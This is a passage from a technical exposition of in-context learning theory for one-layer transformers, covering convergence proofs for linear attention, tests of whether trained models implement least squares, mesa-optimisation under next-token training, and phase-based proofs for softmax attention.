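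The proof next removes $z$ and $Z$. When both are zero, the prediction is $u\, w^\top \hat\Lambda V x_{\text{query}}$, where $\hat\Lambda = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ is the sample covariance of the prompt. The error $\hat{y} - w^\top x_{\text{query}}$ is then linear in $w$. The gradient for $z$ multiplies this error by a factor that does not involve $w$, and the gradient for $Z$ multiplies it by a factor quadratic in $w$. Averaging over tasks leaves first moments of $w$ in the gradient for $z$ and third moments in the gradient for $Z$. Both vanish because the distribution of $w$ is symmetric around zero. The weights with $z = Z = 0$ therefore form an invariant manifold, a set that training never leaves if it starts there.

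On this manifold the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(u\hat\Lambda V - I)\,x_{\text{query}}\right)^2\right] = \frac{u^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma\Lambda V\Lambda V^\top) - u\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 V) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$$

The matrix $\Gamma$ comes from averaging $\hat\Lambda^2$. The sample covariance is correct on average, but its square is too large on average, because of sampling noise. For Gaussian inputs,

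$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\Lambda^2] = \Lambda^2 + \frac{1}{N}\left(\Lambda^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\Lambda\right) = \Gamma\Lambda$$

The proof needs Gaussian inputs at this step because the calculation involves their fourth moments. The calculation also explains why the layer learns $\Gamma^{-1}$ and not $\Lambda^{-1}$. Suppose the inputs have variances 1 and 0.1 in two directions and $N = 20$. Then $\Lambda^{-1}$ would multiply the two directions by 1 and 10, whereas $\Gamma^{-1}$ multiplies them by 0.90 and 6.25. The smaller factors amplify sampling noise less, but lose some accuracy.

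Differentiating the loss gives the coupled equations:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = u\Lambda^2 - u^2\,\Gamma\Lambda V\Lambda, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 V) - u\,\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma\Lambda V\Lambda V^\top)$$

Lu, Lu and Nowicki made the first of these easier to read by writing it along the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. If $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ and $\Gamma$, then

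$$\frac{dV_{ii}}{dt} = u\lambda_i^2(1 - \gamma_i u V_{ii}), \qquad \frac{dV_{ij}}{dt} = -u^2\gamma_i\lambda_i\lambda_j V_{ij} \quad (i \neq j)$$

Each diagonal entry moves towards $1/(\gamma_i u)$, and each off-diagonal entry shrinks. The directions influence each other only through $u$.

### Staying away from the saddle

The gradient is zero at $u = 0$, $V = 0$, so the proof must show that training cannot end there. It uses the conserved quantity from the previous section, $u^2 - \|V\|_F^2$. Both terms equal $\sigma^2$ at initialization, so they remain equal throughout training, and such weights are called balanced. If $u$ reached zero, $V$ would have to be zero too, so the origin is the only saddle that balanced weights could reach. Surfaces where $\|V\|_F$ exceeds $|u|$ contain infinitely many saddles when $d \geq 2$.

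The loss then rules out the origin. Let $\ell = L - \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)$, which is zero whenever $u = 0$. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so if $\ell$ is negative at the start, $u$ can never reach zero. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett bound the initial value:

$$\ell(0) = \frac{\sigma^4}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma\Lambda P\Lambda P) - \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 P) \;\leq\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 P)\left(\sqrt{d}\,\sigma^2\|\Gamma\| - 2\right)$$

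The condition on $\sigma$ makes the last bracket negative. Because $P$ has no negative eigenvalues, $\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 P)$ is positive. Replacing $P$ by $-P$ would make this trace negative, so the step would fail. In one dimension, this replacement gives the bad start $u = 0.1$, $v = -0.1$ from earlier.

Staying positive is not quite enough, since $u$ could still creep towards zero forever. For balanced weights, however, $\ell \geq -\sqrt{d}\,\|\Lambda\|^2 u^2$. Since $\ell$ can't rise above $\ell(0)$, this gives a fixed lower bound:

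$$u^2 \geq \frac{|\ell(0)|}{\sqrt{d}\,\|\Lambda\|^2}$$

The condition on $\sigma$ is stronger than necessary. In the eigenbasis of $\Lambda$, the matrix $P$ has at least one positive diagonal entry. The corresponding $V_{ii}$ moves towards $1/(\gamma_i u)$, which has a positive lower bound because the non-increasing loss keeps $u$ bounded. So $V_{ii}$ cannot approach zero, and neither can $u$, since $u = \|V\|_F \ge V_{ii}$. This gives the lower bound on $u$ that the rest of the proof needs for every positive $\sigma$, using balance and the sign of $P$ but not a small initial scale.

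### The PL inequality and the limit

Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, the squared gradient norm is at least a constant $\mu > 0$ times the excess loss, meaning the loss minus its minimum. Training can therefore slow to a halt only at a global minimum, and the inequality does not require convexity.

To get it, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett complete the square in the loss. Define

$$D = u\Lambda^{1/2}V\Lambda^{1/2} - \Lambda\Gamma^{-1}$$

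which is zero exactly when $uV = \Gamma^{-1}$. Then

$$L - L_{\min} = \frac{1}{2}\left\|\Gamma^{1/2}D\right\|_F^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial V} = u\,\Gamma\Lambda^{1/2}D\Lambda^{1/2}$$

Both expressions are $D$ multiplied by fixed invertible matrices, except that the gradient also has a factor of $u$. The squared gradient is therefore at least some constant times $u^2$ times the excess loss, and the lower bound on $u$ turns this into a PL inequality along the training path. It fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the excess loss is not.

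Under gradient flow the excess loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(L - L_{\min}) = -\|\nabla L\|^2 \leq -\mu(L - L_{\min})$$

and the excess shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\mu t}$. It follows that $D \to 0$ and $uV \to \Gamma^{-1}$. Balance then determines how the product splits between the two factors: since $u = \|V\|_F$, we have $u^2 = \|uV\|_F$, which tends to $\|\Gamma^{-1}\|_F$. An unbalanced start could reach the same predictions with a different split.

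The constant that comes out of the proof is

$$\mu = \frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^2 P)\left(2 - \sqrt{d}\,\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|\right)}{\sqrt{d}\,\|\Lambda\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma^{-1}\Lambda^{-1})\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda^{-1})}$$

The inverses of $\Lambda$ in the denominator make $\mu$ tiny if some direction has little variance, and training really is slow in that direction. For a given $u$, the entry $V_{ii}$ approaches its target at the rate $u^2\lambda_i^2\gamma_i$. In the example with variances 1 and 0.1, the entry for the low-variance direction converges about 700 times more slowly.

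Parts of this proof work in other settings. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett applied it to prompts that each have their own random diagonal covariance. Gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but the layer at that minimum predicts poorly. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* extends the argument to infinitely long prompts, where $\Gamma$ becomes $\Lambda$.

Balance also helps when the key, query and value weights train separately. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) considers prompts with randomly rotated covariances and holds two of the model's other weights at unit norm. The remaining weights keep a common norm $w(t)$, so a single equation describes training. The number that multiplies the data behaves like $w^5$. Near zero, $w$ grows at a rate proportional to $w^4$, which is much slower than in the two-factor model, where small weights grow at a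 rate proportional to their own size.

### The one-dimensional case in numbers

With $\Lambda = 1$ and $N = 20$, $\Gamma = 1 + \frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20} = 1.1$. The matrix $P$ can only be the number 1, so $\sigma = 0.1$ means that $u$ and $v$ both start at 0.1. The theorem's condition holds easily, since $0.01 \times 1.1 = 0.011$. Balance keeps the two weights equal, so the previous section's equation for their product, written here as $s = uv$, becomes

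$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1 - 1.1s)$$

This is the logistic equation, familiar from population growth with limited resources. Starting from $s = 0.01$, its solution is

$$s(t) = \frac{0.909}{1 + 89.9\,e^{-2t}}$$

| Time $t$ | Product $s$ | Loss $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.434 |
| 2 | 0.343 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.743 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.882 | 0.046 |
| Limit | 0.909 | 0.045 |

The product reaches half its limit at $t \approx 2.25$, when $e^{2t} = 89.9$. Starting ten times closer to the saddle, at $\sigma = 0.01$, delays this only to $t \approx 4.56$, because the early growth is exponential. The initial scale matters much more when the key and query weights are separate, as in the model of Kwon and colleagues.

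The limit $1/1.1 = 0.909$ is the best compromise for prompts of 20 examples. On an extremely long prompt, the sample variance is almost exactly 1, so the right factor would be 1, but the trained layer still multiplies by 0.909. Its predictions remain 9% too small however many examples the prompt contains. Only training on longer prompts would correct this.

The PL inequality greatly underestimates how fast the loss falls. In this example the squared gradient is $4.4s$ times the excess loss, so the ratio rises from 0.044 at the start to 4 at the end. The constant $\mu$ can't exceed the smallest ratio, and the theorem's formula gives 0.022. That guarantees a 99% reduction in the excess loss by about $t = 210$, but the reduction actually happens by $t = 3.4$. The theorem is much more informative about where training ends than about how long it takes.

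Starting at $\sigma = 2$ violates the theorem's condition, since $4 \times 1.1 = 4.4$. But training still succeeds, and $s$ falls smoothly from 4 to 0.909.

### Mixtures of regressions

Nothing in the quadratic form depends on the distribution of the task vector, which suggests trying less tidy ones. Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, replaced the Gaussian $w$ with a vector $\beta$ chosen at random from a fixed list of $K$ vectors. They also added noise of variance $\tau^2$ to the labels and set $\Lambda = I$. Write $B = \mathbb{E}[\beta\beta^\top]$ for the covariance of a mixture with mean zero. Their limit is

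$$uV \to \left(\frac{N+1}{N}B + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B) + \tau^2}{N}I\right)^{-1}B$$

The coupled equations, the balance argument and the PL inequality need only small changes to prove this. Label noise adds to the sampling noise and shrinks the gradient step. The preconditioner also takes larger steps along directions in which the task vectors vary more.

However, the mixture affects the trained layer only through $B$, so a Gaussian with the same covariance would produce the same layer. The layer does not identify which of the $K$ vectors generated the prompt. Jin and colleagues construct a deeper transformer that estimates the components by expectation-maximisation, a standard iterative method for mixtures, but they do not prove that training produces it.

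Their convergence theorem needs some repairs. In the mixture model as they define it, every example, including the query, gets its own random $\beta$. The prompt then contains no information about the query's $\beta$, and since the mean is zero, the best prediction is always zero. The limit above is correct when a single $\beta$ generates the whole prompt.

Under that reading, mean zero is still not enough to keep $Z$ at zero, because the gradient for $Z$ contains third moments. Take $d = 1$ and let $\beta$ be 2 with probability one third and $-1$ otherwise. The mean is zero, but the third moment is 2. With $N = 20$ and no label noise, a layer with $z = Z = 0$ has

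$$\frac{dZ}{dt} = 2u(1 - 1.1s)$$

so $Z$ starts to move immediately. The original argument does work for symmetric mixtures, in which $\beta$ and $-\beta$ are equally likely.

The condition on the initial scale is also a problem, because it requires $\sigma^2$ to be at most a multiple of the smallest eigenvalue of $B$. $K$ vectors whose weighted average is zero span at most $K - 1$ dimensions, so this eigenvalue is zero unless $K > d$. For a mixture of two or three regressions in many dimensions, no positive $\sigma$ qualifies. The paper's simulations fall outside the theorem because they use $d = 32$ and at most 20 components. They also train four-layer transformers with Adam from fully random weights.

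This last problem looks easy to fix. The saddle argument only requires the initial loss to be below the loss at $u = 0$. A small enough $\sigma$ ensures this whenever $\mathrm{tr}(BP) > 0$, meaning that the initial matrix has some weight along the task directions. The matrix whose inverse appears in the limit is invertible even when $B$ is not, because it includes a term proportional to $I$.

### Task vectors with non-zero mean

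Suppose now that the task vectors have a mean $m \neq 0$, as they would if all tasks had something in common. The prediction is still a quadratic form, and a version of balance survives. Since every term of the prediction pairs a value-side weight with a key-query weight, gradient flow conserves

$$u^2 + \|z\|^2 - \|V\|_F^2 - \|Z\|^2$$

whatever the data. The argument that $z$ and $Z$ stay at zero is the first to fail. In one dimension with $N = 20$ and a task variance of 1, a layer with $z = Z = 0$ has

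$$\frac{dz}{dt} = m\,v\,(1.15 - 1.25s), \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = (m^3 + 3m)\,u\,(1 - 1.1s)$$

Both weights leave zero at once. At the old solution, $s = 0.909$, the first rate is $0.014\,mv$, so that solution is no longer a stationary point. Without the invariant manifold, the two coupled equations no longer describe training, so they no longer support the saddle argument or the PL inequality. Jin and colleagues left this case open. Kwon and colleagues allow any covariance for the task vectors but still assume that the vectors have mean zero.

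Once $z$ moves away from zero, the prediction gains the term $z^\top\hat\Lambda V x_{\text{query}}$. For a long prompt, $\hat\Lambda$ is close to $\Lambda$, so this term is nearly a fixed linear function of the query, and the layer can use it to approximate $m^\top x_{\text{query}}$, the shared part of every label. The approximation is imperfect because $\hat\Lambda$ varies from prompt to prompt.

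Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, proved that some of this imperfection is unavoidable. They compared linear attention alone with linear attention followed by a linear multilayer perceptron (MLP), which here just multiplies each token by trained matrices. Even with the best possible weights, attention alone has a larger expected squared error, by at least

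$$\frac{2}{3(N+1)}\,m^\top\Lambda m$$

The factor $m^\top\Lambda m$ is the average squared size of the shared part of the labels, so with 40 examples the extra error is at least 1.6% of that. The MLP removes it because the query's token still contains $x_{\text{query}}$ after attention, and the MLP can take its inner product with a stored vector $b$. The best such block computes

$$\hat{y} = b^\top x_{\text{query}} + x_{\text{query}}^\top G\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (y_i - b^\top x_i)\,x_i\right)$$

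with $b = m$ and a suitable matrix $G$. This is again one step of preconditioned gradient descent, but it starts from the average task instead of from zero.

The same gap appears in larger models. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett trained six-layer GPT-2 models, with and without MLPs, on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions with 40 examples per prompt. When the tasks had mean zero, the test loss was 0.003 with MLPs and 0.024 without. When every entry of the mean was 10, it was 0.013 with MLPs and 8.871 without.

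Zhang, Wu and Bartlett also proved that a simplified version of the block, in which gradient flow trains $b$ and $G$ directly, converges from any starting point. For any fixed $G$, the loss is strongly convex in $b$, which forces $b$ towards $m$. Once $b$ is close to $m$, the loss is nearly convex in $G$, so $G$ converges as well. But training $G$ directly replaces the product $uV$ with a single matrix. This removes the saddle at zero, which took most of the effort in the original proof. They acknowledge that their result does not show that the block's actual weights are easy to train.

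## Checking which algorithm the trained layer implements

The convergence theorem gives a formula for the trained layer's output. The further claim that this formula amounts to a known algorithm can be weaker or stronger. The layer and the algorithm may agree on prompts like those in training, agree on every possible prompt, or even reach their answers through the same intermediate steps. Experiments mostly establish the first kind of agreement, but saying that the layer implements a known algorithm usually implies much more.

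Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) formalize this distinction in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. A model has in-distribution in-context learning if its error stays below a fixed tolerance when the function, the examples and the query all come from the training distribution. It has distribution-independent in-context learning if its error stays below the tolerance for any query and any examples that determine the function. Ordinary least squares meets the stronger definition for linear functions.

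### Close to least squares on familiar prompts

On a prompt with $M$ examples, least squares and the trained layer predict

$$\hat{y}_{\text{LS}} = x_{\text{query}}^\top \hat\Lambda^{-1} g, \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{layer}} = x_{\text{query}}^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i$$

where $\hat\Lambda$ is the sample covariance of the inputs in that prompt. Both start from the same vector $g$. Least squares corrects it with a matrix computed from the prompt, and the layer corrects it with a matrix that training stored in the weights. If the prompt is long and comes from the training distribution, $\hat\Lambda$ is close to $\Lambda$. If the training prompts were long too, so is $\Gamma$, and the two predictions nearly coincide.

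Zhang, Frei and Bartlett worked out how nearly. The layer's expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by $O(1/M + 1/N^2)$, where $N$ is the length of the training prompts. For $\Lambda = I$ and noiseless labels, their formula gives the error as a fraction of what the layer would make by always answering zero:

$$\frac{d+1}{M}\left(\frac{N}{N+d+1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d+1}{N+d+1}\right)^2$$

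The term with $M$ comes from sampling noise in the test prompt, so more examples reduce it. The other term comes from the shrinkage built into $\Gamma^{-1}$, which, as in the one-dimensional example, no number of test examples can undo. It makes predictions too small by a proportion of order $1/N$, which becomes $1/N^2$ in the squared error. With $d = 20$:

| Training length | $M = 40$ | $M = 100$ | $M = 1{,}000$ | $M \to \infty$ |
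|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N = 40$ | 34% | 21% | 13% | 12% |
| $N = 100$ | 39% | 17% | 4% | 3% |
| $N = 1{,}000$ | 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.04% |

Least squares makes no error on these prompts once it has 20 examples. So even on familiar data, the layer matches least squares only when both training and test prompts are long.

The agreement extends to some prompts unlike those in training. If the labels are noisy or depend on the inputs nonlinearly, the layer still approaches the best linear fit. The agreement also holds when the query comes from a different distribution, provided that the examples keep the covariance from training.

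### Changing the scale of the inputs

If we multiply every input in the prompt, including the query, by $c$ and generate the labels from the same hidden vector $w$, least squares still gives the right answer, because $\hat\Lambda^{-1}$ shrinks by a factor of $c^2$ and cancels the growth in the products of inputs and labels. The layer's stored matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ doesn't change, so on long prompts its prediction is about $c^2$ times the right answer. Doubling the inputs, for example, makes the prediction about four times too large. The layer therefore does not implement least squares, no matter how often the two agree on prompts like those in training.

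Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate produces the same error, so its performance and that of the layer trained by von Oswald and colleagues got worse together on rescaled inputs. This shared failure is better evidence that the two match than success on easy prompts is.

An obvious remedy is to train on inputs of varying scale. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drew the variance of each direction afresh for every prompt, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The global minimum that gradient flow reaches is then a poor compromise. For very long prompts, a direction with variance $\lambda$ and a fixed multiplier $v$ contributes $\lambda(v\lambda - 1)^2$ to the error. The average over $\lambda$ is smallest at

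$$v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]} = \frac{2}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The correct multiplier is $1/\lambda$, which differs from prompt to prompt. On average the prediction is a third of the true value, and it is too small in the 95% of directions with variance below 3. Even with unlimited examples, the remaining error is a third of the error from always predicting zero. More training cannot help, because no single matrix inverts every covariance.

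Zhang, Frei and Bartlett then tested a much larger model under the same shifts. The model had the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers, softmax attention and multilayer perceptrons, and took 20-dimensional inputs. They trained it on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples, either with identity covariance throughout or with the random exponential variances. At test time they multiplied the random variances by 1, 4 or 9, which scales the inputs by 1, 2 or 3.

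The models trained on identity covariance handled random variances at scale 1 but failed at 4 and 9. Those trained on random variances did better on high-variance prompts, though they still did worse than least squares at 9. A single linear layer trained on the random variances would do far worse. By the formula above, its error at scales 4 and 9 would be 6.3 and 43 times that of always answering zero. So the larger model probably adapts to the prompt's covariance, but only over a limited range.

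The error also spiked whenever test prompts were longer than the training prompts, which the one-layer formula does not predict. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett suspect that GPT-2's positional encodings cause the spike. The model learns a separate vector for each position, and the vectors for positions beyond the training length keep their random initial values. They could not explain why the spike was smaller on high-variance prompts.

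### Do larger transformers run least squares?

The one-layer results are easily read as an account of how GPT models learn from examples. The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* describes getting that impression from the abstract of von Oswald and colleagues' paper. GPT-style models trained on regression are usually said to learn least squares. That claim goes back to *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), where a model working in 20 dimensions had a normalised error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, whereas least squares has zero error from 20 examples onwards.

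The gap between these numbers persists, although it looks small on a plot. *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) found that the error of transformers levels off at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. This could just be imprecise arithmetic in a network that otherwise runs the right algorithm, so tests on unfamiliar prompts are more informative.

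In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space, then tested them on inputs from the other 10 dimensions. Least squares handles both subspaces equally well, but the transformers' error rose steeply on the new one. On prompts that mixed the two, the transformers also did not behave like least squares applied only to the part of the inputs in the training subspace.

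A linear attention layer would also fail this test, because gradient flow leaves its initial weights unchanged in directions where the training inputs have no variance. The gradient for the key-query matrix $V$ is zero in those directions. Failing the test is therefore evidence against least squares, but it is consistent with gradient descent that uses a learned preconditioner.

Rescaling the labels is a stricter test because it can rule out least squares, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and any fixed number of gradient steps from zero all at once. These methods are all linear in the labels, so multiplying every label by $\sigma$ multiplies their predictions by $\sigma$ and their squared error by $\sigma^2$. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer on straight lines with coefficients between $-1$ and 1, where its error was $9 \times 10^{-6}$. With coefficients ten times larger, that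 error would grow to $9 \times 10^{-4}$ for a method linear in the labels. The transformer's error was 27, about 60% of the error from always predicting zero.

Part of the cause is the normalisation step before the output, which limits the size of any prediction. Naim and colleagues therefore trained an otherwise identical model without this step. It was accurate on familiar data but still broke down on larger coefficients. They also found that attention can concentrate on a few examples when the data is unfamiliar, leaving the model too little of the prompt to work from. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) likewise reports that a 12-layer transformer was brittle on unfamiliar regression targets, unlike gradient descent.

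Another way to find disagreements is to search for them. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, looked for small changes to a prompt that force the model to give a chosen wrong answer. For the linear layer, one label is enough. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so changing $y_i$ by

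$$\frac{M\,\Delta}{x_i^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} x_{\text{query}}}$$

moves the prediction by exactly $\Delta$. Least squares has a similar weakness.

If two models compute the same function, an attack on one must work on the other. Attacks on the linear layer failed against GPT-2-style transformers, and attacks transferred poorly between those transformers and least squares. Attacks did transfer between small transformers that differed only in their random seed, but they transferred poorly between large ones. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the same training recipe can produce different algorithms. They may be right, but attacks deliberately search for unusual inputs, so two models can agree almost perfectly on ordinary prompts even when attacks transfer poorly between them.

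### Comparing intermediate steps

Different algorithms can produce matching outputs, so Von Oswald and colleagues ran several tests beyond comparing predictions. One used the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query. The layer's output is linear in the query, so this derivative is the weight vector that the layer in effect fits to the prompt. It pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the weight vector produced by one gradient step. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) applies the same test to classification and also compares losses prompt by prompt, which is stricter than comparing average losses.

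A more demanding test applied the trained layer several times in a row, although it had been trained for a single application. With the step size damped by a factor of 0.75, the loss fell just as it does under repeated gradient descent. To continue the descent, the layer has to leave in the example tokens the part of each label that the current fit doesn't yet explain, even though the training loss didn't directly require this.

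The comparison is less strict with more than one layer. Trained models beat plain gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues compared them with a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step by the matrix $I - \gamma XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs and $\gamma$ is a tuned number. For five layers, they tuned a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. The outputs then matched almost perfectly, but a reference algorithm with ten adjustable numbers is easier to match than one with a single learning rate. Weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones also no longer gave the same loss.

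The training loss may not determine which algorithm the layer learns. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) studies a one-layer linear transformer that processes its own output several times before answering. Training with more repetitions brought the model closer to a general gradient-descent solver and improved its results on unfamiliar data, even though its loss on familiar data was already zero.

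A network must be able to divide to learn least squares itself. With one input variable and no intercept, the least-squares slope is $\sum_i x_i y_i / \sum_i x_i^2$, but linear attention only multiplies and adds. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token by its own spread, can supply the division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares estimate this way. In some of its experiments, small transformers learned to rely mainly on the same construction. They were trained to output the least-squares estimate itself, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that favoured simple solutions. Some other mechanism improved the fit further, and the follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), acknowledges that the earlier network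 is only partly explained.

### Next-token prediction and mesa-optimisers

Language models train on sequences, without separate inputs and labels. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved a convergence theorem for a simple version of this setting, in which every sequence follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = W x_t$$

Each sequence has its own hidden diagonal matrix $W$, whose diagonal entries are random complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates at its own speed and keeps its size. Each token contains $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, and a linear attention layer has to predict $x_{t+1}$. Training starts with one block of the key-query matrix equal to $aI$, one block of the value matrix equal to $bI$, and zeros elsewhere.

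Under a condition on the first vector $x_1$, gradient flow changes only the numbers $a$ and $b$. At the end of training the layer predicts $\hat{W} x_t$, with

$$\hat{W} = \frac{ab}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} x_{i+1}x_i^*$$

where $x_i^*$ is the conjugate transpose of $x_i$. This is exactly one step of gradient descent from $W = 0$ on the least-squares objective $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \|x_{i+1} - Wx_i\|^2$. Zheng and colleagues call such a layer a mesa-optimiser, by which they mean that running it is equivalent to optimising an inner objective on the data in its context.

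The condition requires the average of a product of coordinates of $x_1$ to be zero whenever one coordinate appears to the first power, alone or multiplied by powers of up to three others. Independent coordinates with mean zero and finite moments satisfy it. The condition keeps the gradients of all off-diagonal weights at zero, much as symmetry did for $z$ and $Z$ in the regression proof. This leaves a pair of equations for $a$ and $b$ with the same form as those for $u$ and $v$ in the one-dimensional example. Starting with $a = -b$ would again lead to the saddle at zero, so the theorem has to exclude that case.

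If $x_1$ is always the all-ones vector, the condition fails. The off-diagonal weights then receive non-zero gradients, and Zheng and colleagues proved that the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent. In simulations, the trained blocks were dense matrices with strong diagonals, which suggests that the layer performs a preconditioned step, but nobody has derived the exact limit. Zheng and colleagues recovered the one-step result only by manually blocking the off-diagonal gradients.

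Even when the condition holds, the learned step can predict badly. If $x_1$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, the prediction is on average one fifth of the true next vector, however long the training and test sequences are. Zheng and colleagues conclude that next-token training produces a different kind of in-context learning than training on labelled examples does. A simpler explanation is that this is another case of the exponential-variance failure.

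Because each coordinate keeps its size, every sequence has its own variance $\lambda = x_{1j}^2$ in coordinate $j$. For long sequences, the learned multiplier is once more

$$ab = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

and multiplying by the average variance $\sigma^2$ gives one fifth. A fixed step size cannot suit a variance that changes from one sequence to the next, whatever the training objective. The layer does succeed on Zheng and colleagues' own example, where $x_1$ has a single non-zero coordinate equal to $c$ or $-c$. By the same calculation, it should also succeed if every coordinate of $x_1$ is $c$ or $-c$ at random.

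In AI safety, "mesa-optimiser" usually refers to something more worrying, a trained model that searches for ways to achieve its own objective, possibly one its developers did not intend. The theorem doesn't show that the layer is a mesa-optimiser in this sense. The layer computes a fixed sum of products, compares no alternatives, and cannot check whether its step reduced the inner loss. In the Gaussian case the step usually stops far short of the minimum, and a longer context doesn't change this.

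The result does not even identify least squares as the inner objective. At $W = 0$, the gradient of the squared error is $-\sum_i x_{i+1}x_i^*$. Adding a ridge penalty of any size leaves this gradient unchanged, because the penalty's gradient is zero there. An objective that rewards only correlation between $Wx_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ also has the same gradient, although it is unbounded and so has no optimum. The first step from zero is therefore the same for all of these objectives, and their updates would differ only from the second step, which this layer does not perform.

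## Proving convergence with softmax attention

The convergence proof for linear attention works because the prediction is a quadratic form in the weights. Putting the softmax back destroys this. With $z = Z = 0$ as before, and with the query's own token left out of the sums, the layer predicts

$$\hat{y} = u\,\frac{\sum_i y_i \exp(x_i^\top V x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_k \exp(x_k^\top V x_{\text{query}})}$$

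With softmax attention, the population loss averages squared ratios of exponentials, and this average generally has no closed form for finite prompts. The linear-attention proof needed only the fourth moments of the inputs. The balance between $u$ and $V$ is also no longer conserved. Linear attention conserved it because doubling $u$ and halving $V$ left every prediction unchanged, but softmax puts only $V$ inside the exponential, so the same rescaling generally changes the predictions.

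Training may have no minimum to converge to. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so a layer that should put all its attention on one token can only approach that state, with scores that grow without bound.

With infinitely long Gaussian prompts, the softmax average becomes linear, which avoids the first of these problems. For other cases, theorists mostly use two replacements. They either track the attention on the correct token and bound how long each phase of training lasts, or prove that the direction of the weights converges even though the weights themselves diverge.

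### A phase proof in miniature

Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens and one of them holds the right answer. The values are fixed so that the output equals $a$, the attention on the right token, and the target is 1. If the right token has score $s$ and the others have score 0, then

$$a = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = a(1-a)^2$$

Training starts at $s = 0$, where $a = 1/n$ and the score grows at a rate of 0.081 with 10 tokens and 0.0098 with 100. Growth is slow at first because the right token has little influence on the output, so changing its score hardly changes the loss. The rate peaks at 0.148 when $a = 1/3$, then falls as the error vanishes.

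A phase proof bounds the time each phase takes without solving this equation. It finds a lower bound on the rate at which the score rises during the phase, then divides the total rise by that bound. To bring $a$ up to one half, the score has to rise by $\log(n-1)$, and until then the rate never drops below its starting value. With 10 tokens, this gives at most $2.20/0.081 = 27$ units of time, compared with an exact time of 18. With 100 tokens, it gives at most 469, compared with an exact time of 115.

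From there until $1 - a$ falls to some small $\delta$, the score rises by less than $\log(1/\delta)$ and the rate is at least $\delta^2/2$, so this phase takes at most $2\log(1/\delta)/\delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 461 and the exact time is 71.

The bounds are loose, but they show how the convergence time depends on the number of tokens and the target accuracy. Deriving them also requires only inequalities, which are available when the exact gradient is too complicated to integrate. The loss in the toy case eventually falls like $1/(4t)$, whereas the excess loss for linear attention fell exponentially under the PL inequality.

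### Looking up matching examples

*In-context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2024) applies this method to in-context linear regression. Each input is one of $K$ orthonormal vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_K$, called features, rather than a Gaussian vector. The task vectors have mean zero and identity covariance, and the labels are noiseless. The value weight stays fixed at 1, so gradient descent on the population loss trains only the merged key-query matrix, which starts at zero.

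All examples with the same feature have the same label, so only the total attention on each feature matters. Let $a_m$ be the total for $v_m$. If the query is $v_k$, averaging over tasks gives the loss

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(1 - a_k)^2 + \sum_{m \neq k} a_m^2\right]$$

With softmax attention, the loss is the toy loss plus a penalty for attention on the wrong features. The score between a feature and itself can only rise during training, because its gradient never changes sign. Scores between different features can move either way, and most of the proof is about controlling them.

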